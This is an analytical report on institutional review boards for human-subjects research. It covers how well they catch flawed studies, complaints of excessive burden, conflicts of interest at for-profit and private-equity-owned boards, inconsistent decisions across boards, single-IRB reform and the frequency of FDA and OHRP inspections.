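Two review boards can have the same refusal rate even if one catches 90 percent of the unacceptable studies it receives and the other catches 10 percent. Counting requests for changes would not show which board is better, since both might ask for a clearer consent form in most of the studies they approve. To compare them, someone has to know which studies were unacceptable without relying on the boards' decisions.

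One way is a seeded test, in which a tester plants protocols with known flaws among the real ones. If each board received ten planted protocols as bad as the 20 in the example, Board A would catch about nine and Board B about one. The other way is to track what happens to people in approved studies. This is slower, because a bad study may hurt nobody. If one in ten unacceptable studies caused a serious injury, about two of the 18 that Board B approved would do so, and probably neither of the two that Board A approved. A small board could take years to review 1,000 protocols, and people sometimes get hurt in well-designed studies too.

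Few studies have tested boards by sending them deliberately flawed protocols. Before GAO did so, Goldman and Katz sent 32 university IRBs three protocols with serious ethical problems, flawed designs and incomplete consent forms, and 22 boards took part. A substantial number approved the flawed designs, according to the National Academies summary of the 1982 study. The boards often objected to the consent forms but did not consistently identify what was wrong with them. One board's chair replied that judging scientific design was not an IRB's job, which seems to conflict with the current rule that a study's design must be sound.

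A federal advisory committee on radiation experiments had two people reread the documents for each of 125 studies that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. They gave 14 percent of the studies one of the two worst scores on a five-point scale of ethical concern, and all of these studies posed more than minimal risk. That is double the highest refusal rate in the table of countries above. The sample was heavy on radiation research, and a bad score was only a second opinion, so it doesn't prove that anyone was harmed. Still, the result suggests that boards were approving more questionable studies than they stopped.

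Federal agencies still have no agreed measure of how well IRBs protect people. In 2023 GAO suggested that mock protocols and peer audits of board decisions could help measure this, according to the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers are working on the problem.

### The case that boards do too much

Many researchers have the opposite complaint, that boards delay and distort harmless work. Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan and author of *The Censor's Hand*, called the system "deeply unethical" in a 2018 lecture. He described a study of vitamin A for newborns in intensive care. One hospital's IRB refused it because it considered the benefits already proven, and another refused because it considered the effects too poorly understood. The doctors could have given or withheld vitamin A without asking either board, and needed approval only to compare the results.

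Simon Whitney, a physician, argues in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) that such obstacles lead to deaths by delaying better treatments. If a new treatment would save 1,000 lives a year (an invented figure), introducing it 30 days late would mean about 80 more deaths. But a faster board would not prevent those deaths if the treatment would be held up anyway, for example because the company is still manufacturing the drug while the board deliberates.

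The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman, who wrote *The Ethics Police?*, has focused on the differences between boards, which he blames for delaying studies at multiple sites. In *Do IRB Meetings Follow the Common Rule?*, he called for shared guidelines for interpreting the regulations. Other complaints are about pettiness. *Frustration with IRB Bureaucracy & Despotism* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2011) reports that when 12 IRBs reviewed a general brochure about the risks and benefits of joining a clinical trial, all of them wanted revisions and one rejected it, objecting to the word "hope."

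Reviews typically take weeks. The median UK review took 29 days for commercial research and 28 for other research in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review*. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* reported that the median IRB review at seven American sites lengthened from 24 to 30 days during a project to introduce separate committees to review scientific merit. Boston University completed three-quarters of its full-board reviews within 41 days in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction*. Reviews also take labor. The 75,000 hours that English members gave in 2024 equal roughly 40 full-time jobs, not counting the time researchers spend filling in forms.

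Whether these burdens are excessive depends on how much protection review adds. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, examined the complaint that review burdens research without adding protection. They found this likely in only one situation, when several local boards review the same multicenter study. They also noted that nobody was gathering systematic national evidence on the question, so their findings can't rule out unnecessary burdens elsewhere.

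Some low-risk research seems to pass review easily. In a 1987 survey of American political science departments, boards had approved 159 protocols without changes and 22 after changes, and had rejected none. This may somewhat reassure anyone who fears censorship, but it also raises the question of what the reviews achieved. Fewer than half of the department chairs responded, and the figures leave out projects that researchers abandoned before applying.

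The two criticisms are compatible. Schneider thought that boards obstruct harmless studies and would probably let truly dangerous ones through. A board that spends its meeting on the wording of a consent form can delay a safe study and overlook the danger in the next one. The boards that Lidz and colleagues recorded discussed consent far more reliably than they weighed risks against benefits. Cutting the number of reviews would help reduce delays, which was the aim of the 2020 requirement for a single IRB in much federally funded research. But when one board reviews a trial for twenty hospitals, the other nineteen hospitals' boards can't catch what it misses.

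## How do conflicts of interest affect the reviewers?

Most of the people who can put pressure on an IRB want the study to go ahead. The scientist wants to start work, the university wants the grant and the drug company wants results. The volunteers have the most to gain from a thorough review, but most of them don't know the board exists, as Jonathan Green, director of the NIH office that protects research subjects, pointed out in *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research?* (2023).

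Conflicts of interest can arise in three ways. An institution may gain from research that its own board reviews, a member may have ties to the sponsor or the scientist, and an independent board may depend on fees from the company whose trial it is reviewing. Federal rules restrict only the conflicts of individual members.

### Institutions that gain from the research

A university hospital that runs a large drug trial gets money and often prestige from it, and some universities also profit from drugs their faculty developed. The same institution decides how much staff and money the IRB's office gets. Green noted that scientists who dislike a board's decisions can complain to the institution's leaders or take their grants elsewhere. The board can be under pressure to approve studies without any official ordering it to, because its staff can see which decisions cause trouble.

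GAO found that neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's rules require a board to manage this kind of conflict, though HHS has published guidance on it. Four of the five institution-based IRBs that GAO questioned bar people who raise research money from sitting on the board. Some institutions also track their investments in sponsors and may send a study they have a stake in to an outside board, but that board may be a company that depends on review fees.

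Loyalty to colleagues is harder to detect than an investment. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of American IRBs for two hours each. He found that members may want to help the scientists whose work they review, or may be competing with them. He described some of these conflicts as indirectly financial, because the money would go to a member's colleagues or institution. A cardiologist who owns no shares in a drug company might still hesitate to block a trial that pays for half the nurses in the cardiology department.

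### Members with ties to companies

A member who consults for a drug company has a reason to review its trials leniently, and perhaps a competitor's harshly. Federal rules bar members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflict of interest, but the ban works only if someone knows about the conflict. Klitzman found that members often decide for themselves whether to step aside.

The best evidence on members' ties comes from two surveys by Eric Campbell, a health policy researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues. Of the 574 IRB members at 100 institutions who responded to the first survey, 36 percent reported at least one financial relationship with a company in the past year. The relationships counted included research funding, consulting, royalties, stock and seats on corporate boards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical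 trials*. One-third of members said their institution had no formal process for disclosing such ties or that they did not know of one.

More than 85 percent said that their colleagues' ties did not influence their decisions. That isn't very reassuring, since people often misjudge what has influenced them.

In 2014 Campbell's group repeated the survey among members at the 115 most research-intensive medical schools and teaching hospitals. They compared the 493 responses with 439 from 2005. In 2014, 32 percent of members had any industry tie, compared with 37 percent in 2005, but the difference was not statistically significant.

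Members had become more open about their conflicts, however. Among those who reported a conflict, the share who did not always disclose it to the board fell from 45 percent in 2005 to 20 percent in 2014, according to GAO's summary. Even in 2014, 32 percent of this group did not always leave the room when the board discussed the study that posed the conflict, and 25 percent had voted on such a study. These percentages cover only members who reported a conflict, not all members with industry ties. A consultant for one company has a conflict only when a study that affects that company comes before the board.

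Better policies may explain some of the improvement. *Conflicts of Interest in Research* (2007) found that about three-quarters of 121 medical schools with NIH funding had written rules on IRB members' conflicts, though their definitions varied substantially. The Harvard Gazette (2009) reported a study by Christine Vogeli and colleagues showing that many IRBs still did not require members to disclose industry ties. Of the 11 organizations in GAO's 2023 report, nine required disclosure on appointment, but only six had a process for updating it. Just one said it checked its doctors against the public register of payments from drug and device companies.

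Green considers a member's shareholding a fairly minor problem, because it is easy to identify and an IRB's review rarely affects how a study turns out. One vote among ten may also matter little. But boards rely heavily on one or two primary reviewers, as Candilis, Lidz and colleagues found, so a member with a conflict could do more harm by presenting the study than by voting on it. Campbell's surveys did not show whether boards with conflicted members approved worse studies.

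### The growth of boards that charge fees

Sponsors and institutions pay an independent IRB to review their studies. Even if the IRB charges the same fee whether it approves or refuses a study, it could lose the customer's next trial by refusing one. Lemmens and Freedman (2000) called this a structural conflict of interest in *Ethics Review for Sale*. They argued that the existing rules on conflicts were inadequate and relied on the fairness and good judgment of individual members. Members' disclosures would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the IRB's business.

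Independent boards first grew because many researchers had no other board to go to. In 1981 the FDA extended its IRB requirement to trials outside institutions, such as those in private doctors' offices. Drug companies were also paying for more research, and around 1989 their spending on clinical trials passed NIH's entire budget. Lemmens and Elliott report in *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* that the share of trials in academic settings then fell from 63 percent in 1994 to 26 percent in 2004. The single-IRB requirement later sent independent boards more work.

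GAO found that independent boards reviewed 25 percent of investigational drug research in 2012, 41 percent in 2020 and 48 percent in 2021, the first year since at least 2012 in which they reviewed more of it than university boards did. Investigators supply this information voluntarily, and it leaves out medical devices. FDA officials warned that the pandemic had restricted research at universities and hospitals, so some of the increase in 2020 and 2021 may have been temporary.

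Later estimates are less precise. The New York Times' *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research* (2025) put the for-profit share at more than half of American drug trials, without giving the year. A 2020 Penn Medicine news release put it at about 70 percent of drug and device trials combined. Because the two figures count different things, they are not evidence of a decline.

The number of independent boards shrank while their share of the work grew. GAO identified 31 organizations that ran independent boards as of April 2021, and estimated that 19 were still doing so by the time of its review. Western IRB and Copernicus Group merged in 2012 to form WCG, which acquired four more boards. Chesapeake and Schulman Associates had bought six boards between them before they merged in 2017 to form Advarra, which bought another three.

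By 2021 WCG and Advarra reviewed about 92 percent of the investigational drug research that went to independent boards. Independent boards handled 48 percent of all such research, so the two companies reviewed roughly 44 percent of the total.

Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, paid for much of this consolidation. Boston Ventures bought Western in 2007, and Arsenal bought it in 2012. John Ennever, then a vice president at Western, told the Times that Arsenal first laid off 30 percent of the workforce and also replaced outside panel members with Western employees. Arsenal declined to comment. In 2022 Blackstone, the world's largest private equity firm, and another fund announced a majority investment in Advarra.

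### Owners on both sides of a review

Private equity added a conflict that ordinary fees do not create, since the same investor can own part of both the reviewer and the company under review. In late 2019 Novo Holdings, the parent of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, invested in WCG, and two Novo Holdings officials later joined WCG's corporate board. From 2012 until that investment, Novo Nordisk chose WCG to review 17 trials, or about two a year. Over the next six years, it chose WCG for at least 46, or nearly eight a year, according to records that the Times obtained.

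The investment may not have caused the increase. Novo Nordisk was testing semaglutide, the main ingredient in Ozempic, for many new uses in those years, and independent boards were also winning more business overall. The reviews are confidential, so the Times could not show that WCG treated Novo leniently. Novo said it expected its partners to meet strict ethical standards.

Advarra has a similar connection. Blackstone owns Clarus, a company that pays for trials of experimental drugs. The Times found that Advarra had reviewed trials of at least ten drugs in the Clarus portfolio. Blackstone said it did not make operational decisions for the companies developing those drugs, and Advarra said Blackstone had never tried to influence a review.

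Both companies also sell other services to drugmakers. WCG bought 31 companies that recruit volunteers, plan studies, train investigators and do similar work, and now earns more from helping run trials than from reviewing them. A strict decision could therefore put more than the review fee at risk. In a 2021 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, WCG denied that it had a conflict of interest, but warned investors that regulators might say selling both kinds of service "compromises the integrity of the IRB decisions."

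Four former Advarra employees described pressure to process consent forms faster, and three of them said there were quotas. Advarra denied imposing quotas or paying bonuses for speed or volume. Even if these accounts are accurate, they concern the staff who edited the forms and do not show that board members had to vote quickly.

### Do paid boards protect people less well?

The case against paid boards is mostly about incentives. Lemmens and Elliott argued that a board whose clients are the research sponsors has a basic conflict of interest, which is especially dangerous when regulation is weak. In their 2006 debate, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel replied that no data linked a board's profit status to the quality of its reviews, and that accreditation and regulatory records suggested for-profit boards were at least as good as many academic ones.

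In *Research Ethics Boards*, Lemmens and Elliott (2006) later replied to members of a for-profit committee who had defended its work. They said that good performance by one or two boards would not remove the conflict. That is true, just as a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case even if nobody can prove that the judge would rule unfairly. But because this argument does not depend on how well boards perform, it cannot show how much harm the conflict does. A government deciding whether to replace a large part of its review system would still want to know whether volunteers are worse off.

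*Institutional Review Board Quality, Private Equity, and Promoting Ethical Human Subjects Research* (Fernandez Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2020) explains why it is hard to find out how conflicts of interest affect reviewers. Besides the problem with approval rates, a board can follow every regulation without achieving the ethical aims behind them. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist and lawyer, told Coons she feared that pressure from investors would encourage for-profit boards to do only what the rules require when they could have made a study better, not that they would break the rules. An inspector checking for violations would probably miss a board that did only the minimum.

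Her co-author, Stephen Rosenfeld, was chief executive of Western after Boston Ventures bought it, and later chaired a board at Advarra. He said that the reviewers on these boards are well-intentioned, but that the companies set their procedures and decide which questions reach them. *Conflicts of interest in institutional review boards are a threat* (Green and Rosenfeld, 2023) went further and proposed publicly funded nonprofit boards. Rosenfeld has an interest in that proposal, which the paper disclosed, because he co-founded a nonprofit board called North Star.

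Paid boards do have advantages. Their members can treat review as a profession, while a university board often consists of unpaid professors with other jobs. Paid boards may meet at least weekly, so they can decide quickly without rushing the review. Their members are also less likely to know the scientist personally. Two boards without private equity funding told GAO that investors had helped pay for training that staff across the industry could use.

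Four independent boards in GAO's sample took about a week to give a new study its first review, whereas three institution-based boards took three to eight weeks. Final approval took about three weeks at two independent boards and 18 weeks at two institution-based ones. These are too few boards to establish a general difference, and we can't tell from the figures whether the extra weeks went into improving studies or waiting for the next meeting.

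The evidence on how carefully commercial boards review research is thin and contradictory. Lisa Shea, a former manager at a company that supports clinical research, had worked on 80 to 100 industry trials and told the Times that commercial panels "very, very rarely ask questions." Advarra said it recommended changes to the vast majority of protocols. Both claims could be true, because a board can change the wording of a consent form without asking a hard question about the drug.

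Advarra approved a drug trial in which 274 volunteers had genes that made them more likely to suffer brain injuries from the drug. The protocol stipulated that they would not learn their genetic test results. Two of the high-risk volunteers died, and more than 100 other people had bleeding or swelling in the brain. Advarra said that ethics panels outside the United States had approved the same protocol. Even if the decision was wrong, Advarra's fee may not have been the reason.

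GAO's 2009 undercover test doesn't settle whether charging for reviews biases boards either, because the two boards that rejected the fake study charged for reviews, as did Coast, which approved it. GAO's later interviews suggest that independent boards may monitor studies less closely after approval, since only two of the six independent boards made routine visits to research sites, compared with four of the five institution-based ones.

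Researchers could learn more if the large commercial boards let them observe their work. Between 2015 and 2017, a research team asked 49 boards that review multisite studies to take part in interviews or let observers into their meetings. Nine of the 11 academic boards took part in some way, but only seven of the 30 commercial ones did, and the four largest commercial boards all declined. Some commercial administrators were willing to take part but said their companies' owners refused because they saw no business advantage. Advarra later said in IRB Advisor's *More Research Needed Into How IRBs Operate and Make Decisions* that it considered such research important and had participated in an NIH-funded study of single IRBs.

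So the concern about incentives is reasonable, but nobody has shown that paid boards protect volunteers less well than university boards. This lack of evidence only weakly supports the companies, because the largest of them turned down a chance to provide some.

### Shopping for a lenient board

A sponsor that dislikes one board's answer could try another, a practice known as IRB shopping or forum shopping. Lemmens and Elliott complained in 2006 that the rules did not prevent it. A company that can choose among several boards has more opportunity to do this than a university's scientists, who usually have to use the board their institution chooses.

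The 2009 test showed that shopping for a board could work, since a real company could have ignored the two refusals and used Coast's approval. It did not measure how often sponsors move a study to another board after a refusal, which would require records linking one board's refusal to another's later approval of the same protocol.

Sponsors may also shop for a board before any board has refused them. A sponsor can learn from experience which board asks for the fewest changes and send its next trial there. The records would show no refusal, and the sponsor could truthfully say it chose the board for speed. The public can't easily study these choices because a federal database treats the names of the review boards Novo uses as proprietary information and removes them.

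Consolidation may have changed this conflict of interest without removing it. Fewer large boards now compete for a sponsor's business, and a company with hundreds of customers can better afford to lose one. But WCG and Advarra sell so many other services that a large drugmaker's business may be worth far more to them than it was to a small independent board.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

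The companies' main safeguard is to separate the people who sell reviews from those who conduct them. Independent boards told GAO they forbid members from owning shares in the company and keep sales staff out of meetings. Some also keep investors from seeing protocols. Ten of the 11 organizations in GAO's sample had some procedure for handling organizational conflicts of interest. But several experts said there was no evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

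Separating sales from review can stop salespeople from pressuring reviewers, but it doesn't prevent the company from hiring too few staff or promising customers a decision within days. Rosenfeld said that acceptance of for-profit review originally depended on these controls, and that concern about them faded as the industry grew.

Fernandez Lynch and Rosenfeld hoped that independent nonprofit boards could keep the professional reviewers and large scale of commercial boards while spending any surplus on better review. Such a board would have no investors, but if it depended on fees, it would still need sponsors to choose it. Green and Rosenfeld's proposal for public funding would remove that need, though politicians who want faster trials could still put pressure on the board.

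England's publicly run committees give some idea of how such boards might perform. Their median time for commercial research is 29 days, not much longer than the three weeks that two independent American boards reported to GAO, although the two figures may not cover the same stages.

Pooled fees would be a smaller change. Every sponsor would pay into a common fund, which would pay boards a standard amount for each review, whatever they decided. If sponsors could still pick the board, a lenient one would attract more reviews and therefore more money, so an outside body would also have to assign the studies, by rotation or by lot among boards with the right expertise.

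| Remedy | Who would pay the board? | Who would choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separating sales staff from reviewers | Sponsor or institution | Sponsor or institution |
| Nonprofit boards that charge fees | Sponsor or institution | Sponsor or institution |
| Publicly funded boards | Government | Depends on the design |
| Pooled fees alone | Common fund | Sponsor or institution |
| Pooled fees with assigned boards | Common fund | Outside body |

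To keep sponsors from paying or choosing their review boards, the boards would have to be assigned to studies and paid from public money or a common fund. Board members with their own ties to industry would still need to disclose them and recuse themselves.

Official proposals have been more modest. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Sherrod Brown and Bernie Sanders began investigating two of the largest for-profit IRBs in 2019 and asked for the GAO report the following year. GAO's four recommendations dealt with registry data, inspections and ways to measure effectiveness, and would not change who pays the boards. *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), from Warren's office, presented as a finding the claim that these boards are "beholden to their clients", but GAO had attributed that claim to some of the people it interviewed.

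The same is true of the reforms that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures was seeking in July 2026. Its *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* criticized private equity's role but asked mainly for performance standards, more resources for federal oversight and a requirement that boards assess whether a trial is scientifically valid. Clear standards might make a lenient board easier to recognize. They would matter even more if an outside body assigned the boards, because a sponsor with a safe trial could no longer leave a slow or unreasonable board for a better one.

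## Why do boards reach different decisions on the same study?

A trial at forty hospitals may go before forty IRBs, all applying the same federal rules to the same protocol. Their decisions often differ, sometimes widely. In one case, a board rejected a study as too risky, while ten others thought its risk too low to need a full meeting. Either some of those boards were wrong, or the rules allow more than one answer and whether a study goes ahead depends partly on which board reviews it.

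### One protocol, many boards

The university boards that reviewed Goldman and Katz's three flawed protocols in 1982 judged the same documents differently, according to the National Academies.

Later researchers compared how different boards reviewed the same real study. McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues (2003), in *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study*, surveyed the 42 centers taking part in a genetic study of cystic fibrosis, and 31 replied. Their boards rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review and 24 sent it to a full meeting. The number of consent forms they required ranged from one to four. Ten boards did not require assent, meaning a child's own agreement, so whether a child had a say could depend on the hospital treating them.

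*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Lee Green and colleagues, 2006) describes how 43 Veterans Affairs sites reviewed the same observational study, which was designed to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites granted expedited review, 31 required full review, one exempted the study and one rejected it. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them insisted on those changes. Review took between 52 and 798 days, depending on the site.

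In Britain one committee normally decides for all of a study's sites, so disagreements between committees rarely come to light. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi submitted identical documents to 12 committees, with the Health Research Authority's help. The committees did not know which of their applications was the test. The trial would compare stopping and continuing premature babies' milk feeds during a blood transfusion, both common practices, and would include babies unless their parents opted out. Nine committees approved it, some after asking for changes. Three refused, all because they considered opt-out consent invalid. One wrote that it "is not a concept that the Committee recognises." Only 27 of the 88 committees invited had agreed to take part, so the 12 may not be typical.

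The authority also runs exercises in which the committees know they are taking part. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analyzed two of them. Of the fifteen committees that considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections, nine wanted changes or more information and six gave an unfavorable opinion. Twenty committees considered a study of boxes meant to make it safer for parents to sleep beside a newborn, and split fifteen to five. The committees couldn't question the researchers, which probably made refusals more common than in a real review.

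The committees also disagreed about what was wrong. In the herbal medicine exercise they raised 130 different points between them, but only eight came up at more than half of the committees.

In 2002, Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned the chairs of 188 American boards and asked them to classify the risk of various procedures for healthy 11-year-olds (*How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, 2004). The classification matters because a board cannot approve a study that poses more than a "minor increase over minimal risk" to children unless the study might directly benefit the children taking part.

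| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electrical test of muscles | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug dose with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

About a quarter of the board chairs surveyed by telephone would have had to refuse a study that gave healthy children an allergy test, two-thirds could have approved it, and the rest answered "don't know." The chairs answered individually, and discussion with a full board might have changed some of their answers.

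### Local facts, interpretation and chance

Some disagreement is legitimate, since one hospital may treat many people who don't speak English or may lack an intensive care unit, and state laws differ. Differences between countries can be larger. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval for international multicenter clinical studies* (2024) describes a study that approached more than 60 sites, mostly in poorer countries. Of the boards with available data, 76 percent required a full review and 73 percent agreed to waive consent. National law presumably explains part of this variation. Among boards at the sites that took part, 82 percent had waived consent, compared with 47 percent at the other sites, so the disagreement may have affected which patients the study could include.

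But local boards often make changes that have little to do with local facts. Ravina and colleagues (2010) examined a Parkinson's disease trial at 42 sites, 37 of which used their own boards. The consent form had an average of 5.2 local changes per site, and 76 percent of the changes involved the institution's standard wording, according to a literature review by the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2021).

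Local facts can't explain Shah's results either, because every chair was classifying the same procedures in the same hypothetical children. They also don't explain why three of Gale's committees refused a trial that nine others accepted under the same national rules. The committees disagreed about what counts as valid consent.

Chance is harder to measure. A decision may depend on who attends that day or which member is the primary reviewer. None of these experiments can separate such accidents from a board's settled views, because each board considered the protocol only once. A test would have to send the same board the same protocol again, perhaps a year later, without its members recognizing it. Chance may have played a part in the British exercises, where Trace and Kolstoe found no clear reason in the minutes why similar discussions had ended in different opinions, though the minutes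 may have omitted the reason.

### Why the same rules produce different answers

The standards are vague. The Common Rule defines minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life but doesn't specify how large those risks are, and the rules for research on children don't define a "minor increase" over minimal risk. It can also be unclear whose daily life counts. Six percent of the chairs in Shah's survey thought a spinal tap without sedation posed minimal risk to sick children who had already had many of them, compared with 2 percent for healthy children. Some chairs were apparently comparing the risk with the sick child's own daily life, which would let researchers expose sick children to more risk than healthy ones.

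Even Shah and colleagues had trouble comparing the risks of research with those of daily life. They criticized the 59 percent of chairs who thought the drug dose too risky, arguing that its risk of death, about 1 in 100,000, is the same as a child's risk on one rush-hour car trip across town. That estimate for the car trip looks far too high. The United States had about 1.5 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2002, which puts the risk of a ten-mile trip closer to 1 in 7 million. The chairs may have judged the dangers of daily life better than Shah and colleagues did. NIH's biosafety rules give committees more guidance by sorting microbes into four risk groups.

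Unlike courts, boards also have no binding precedents. An IRB need not follow another board's decision on the same protocol, or even know about it. Boards rarely publish their decisions, so a new board has little to learn from. Gale and colleagues urged the Health Research Authority to create a searchable collection of past decisions. The authority had already proposed a formal way of recording and sharing them. However, following precedent could spread a bad early decision to every later board. Gale's group didn't want rigid rules on opt-out consent and thought committees might do better to judge it case by case.

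The evidence that differences in expertise cause boards to disagree is weak. In Shah's survey, neither the chair's profession nor having a pediatrician on the board significantly predicted how the chair rated the risks. The chair's age did for some procedures, which chairs aged 60 or over tended to rate as less risky than chairs under 50 did. In Gale's test, one of the six committees that specialized in research on children refused the trial, as did two of the other six, but that difference is too small to support a conclusion.

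*Institutional Review Board Assessment* (2020) argues that we should expect some variation because the ethical problems are hard and each board has few members. That seems right for a question like opt-out consent, where reasonable people disagree about what parents are owed. But it's a poor excuse for the Veterans Affairs sites that asked researchers to make a study riskier.

### One board for every site

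The American reform aimed mainly to end repeated reviews of the same study. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* (2022) traces it to July 2011, when OHRP began revising the rules for multisite studies. In January 2018, NIH began requiring a single IRB for most of the multisite research it funds, and in January 2020 the Common Rule extended the requirement to most federally funded multisite research.

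Under a single IRB, the other institutions sign agreements to rely on its decision and tell it about state law and other local matters. They can still decline to take part. *Local context review by single institutional review boards* (2024) notes that nobody has properly specified which local matters the single board needs to know about. A hospital that sends too little may leave the board unaware of a real problem, while sending everything repeats much of the local review that the single IRB was meant to replace.

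The single-board requirement still doesn't cover privately funded drug trials. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cooperative research* (1981) allows but doesn't require sites to share a review or rely on another board. The FDA proposed to change this in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), which would require American sites in a multisite study to rely on one board. In June 2026 the health department announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up clinical trials. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026) reported that the FDA still intended to pursue the rule, and BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted that formal rulemaking can take more than a year. The rule would matter most to hospitals that still review industry trials themselves.

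Multicenter research was the only area where Silberman and Kahn had found reasonably good evidence of needless burden, so the reform had a sound case behind it. It is much less clear whether the reform has worked. Its main purpose was to start studies sooner, but *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (2023) found that institutions lacked the systems to check whether this happened. Anecdotal reports suggested that faster starts were possible, but many investigators and review offices felt that the policy had only moved the work elsewhere or had added to it. *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate* (2022) also described evidence of benefit as scarce.

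Some of the trouble with single review may be temporary. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review in the Trial Innovation Network* (2022) reported a measurable improvement among lead research teams that had been through the process before. It also said that planners had paid too little attention to the true cost of single review and had judged it only by efficiency. Nobody knows whether volunteers are safer when one board reviews a study or when many do.

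### What a second board adds

Review by a single board hides disagreement between boards without making their judgment more consistent. If Gale's trial had gone to one committee, as is usual, the decision would have depended on which committee reviewed it, and nobody would have known that others would have disagreed. Using a single board also removes the chance that a second one will catch what the first missed.

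That chance is worth more if boards make different mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each board has a 70 percent chance of noticing a dangerous flaw in a protocol. One board misses it 30 percent of the time. If the boards' errors are independent, two boards both miss it only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), and three boards all miss it less than 3 percent of the time.

Real boards do not err independently. They read the same documents, so if the researchers leave out an alarming animal test, every board may miss it. They also follow the same regulations and tend to give consent forms more attention than risk. A board that knows others have already approved a study may review it less carefully.

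To see how much this matters, suppose that 20 percent of dangerous flaws are invisible in the documents and that each board independently catches 87.5 percent of the rest. Each board still catches 70 percent overall, but adding boards now helps much less:

| Number of boards | All miss the flaw, if errors are independent | All miss the flaw, if 20% of flaws are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
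| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 3% | 20% |

No number of extra boards can bring the last column below 20 percent. Only better information can do that.

The old system did not get the full benefit of its extra boards. A local board that noticed a flaw could keep the study out of its own hospital, but other hospitals could still run it. If each of twenty hospitals' boards had a 70 percent chance of noticing the flaw, about 14 hospitals would keep the study out and six would let it in. A single board with the same chance would protect all twenty hospitals 70 percent of the time and none the rest of the time, so the average would also be 14. Extra boards protect more people only if one board's objection leads the researchers to fix the protocol everywhere.

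Adding boards also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of twenty boards independently has a 5 percent chance of objecting to a sound study, the chance that at least one objects is 64 percent.

The British exercises suggest that different committees notice different things, which is a reason to have a second review. But in the herbal medicine exercise, most of the points that only a minority of committees raised were administrative, and many concerned the wording of information sheets. A second board picked at random might therefore add mostly paperwork. A second board would probably be more useful if it reviewed only the riskiest studies, had expertise the first board lacked, and could demand the underlying safety data. Sending a random sample of other protocols to a second board, without telling it what the first decided, would show how often boards still disagree.

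## Do inspection and accreditation show which boards work?

Inspection and accreditation mostly show whether a board keeps proper records and follows required procedures, and rarely test whether it can recognize a dangerous study. A thorough inspection can reveal bad judgment, but federal agencies do few of them, and the main private accreditor doesn't audit boards' decisions.

### What inspectors check

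The FDA and OHRP both inspect boards routinely, and also "for cause" when someone alleges a violation. According to GAO, an FDA inspector reads a board's written procedures, its membership lists and up to 12 months of minutes, interviews staff and members, and examines the files of up to three protocols. The minutes should show whether enough members were present and whether anyone with a conflict of interest voted. The inspector can also check that consent forms contain everything the rules require.

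OHRP's inspections are more thorough. A team of eight to ten people examines the institution's whole system for protecting research subjects, including the work of its researchers. The team reads documents from 30 to 50 studies and at least six months of board minutes, and watches one or two meetings.

An inspector's chance of finding a bad approval depends heavily on how many protocols the inspector reviews. Suppose a board has approved 980 protocols, including 18 that it should have refused. If the inspector picks three at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 18 is about 5 percent. With 40 protocols, it is slightly more than 50 percent. The inspector would still have to notice what was wrong with the protocol.

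If the FDA finds serious problems at a board, it usually sends a warning letter. It can also stop the board from approving new studies, bar new volunteers from existing ones, and eventually disqualify the board. OHRP can require a plan of correction, put conditions on an institution's assurance, or suspend the assurance, as it did at Johns Hopkins.

### How often they visit

The FDA completed 1,599 inspections of boards in fiscal years 2010 through 2021, or about 133 a year. OHRP completed 88, or about seven a year, and 29 of those were routine. Its officials said they aim for three or four routine inspections a year, but the office completed one in 2018, one in 2019 and none in the next two years.

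Neither agency oversees all of the country's 2,300 boards, so dividing these numbers into that total would be misleading. As of April 2021, the FDA oversaw 1,481 boards at 1,042 organizations and OHRP oversaw 2,149 boards at 1,641 organizations, including 1,327 boards that both oversaw. The table's estimates of how long an average board or organization would wait between visits are based on each agency's own totals.

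| Agency and pace | Inspections a year | Wait per organization | Wait per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, all inspections, 2010–2021 | 133 | 8 years | 11 years |
| OHRP, all inspections, 2010–2021 | 7 | 224 years | 293 years |
| OHRP, goal for routine inspections | 3 to 4 | 410 to 547 years | 537 to 716 years |

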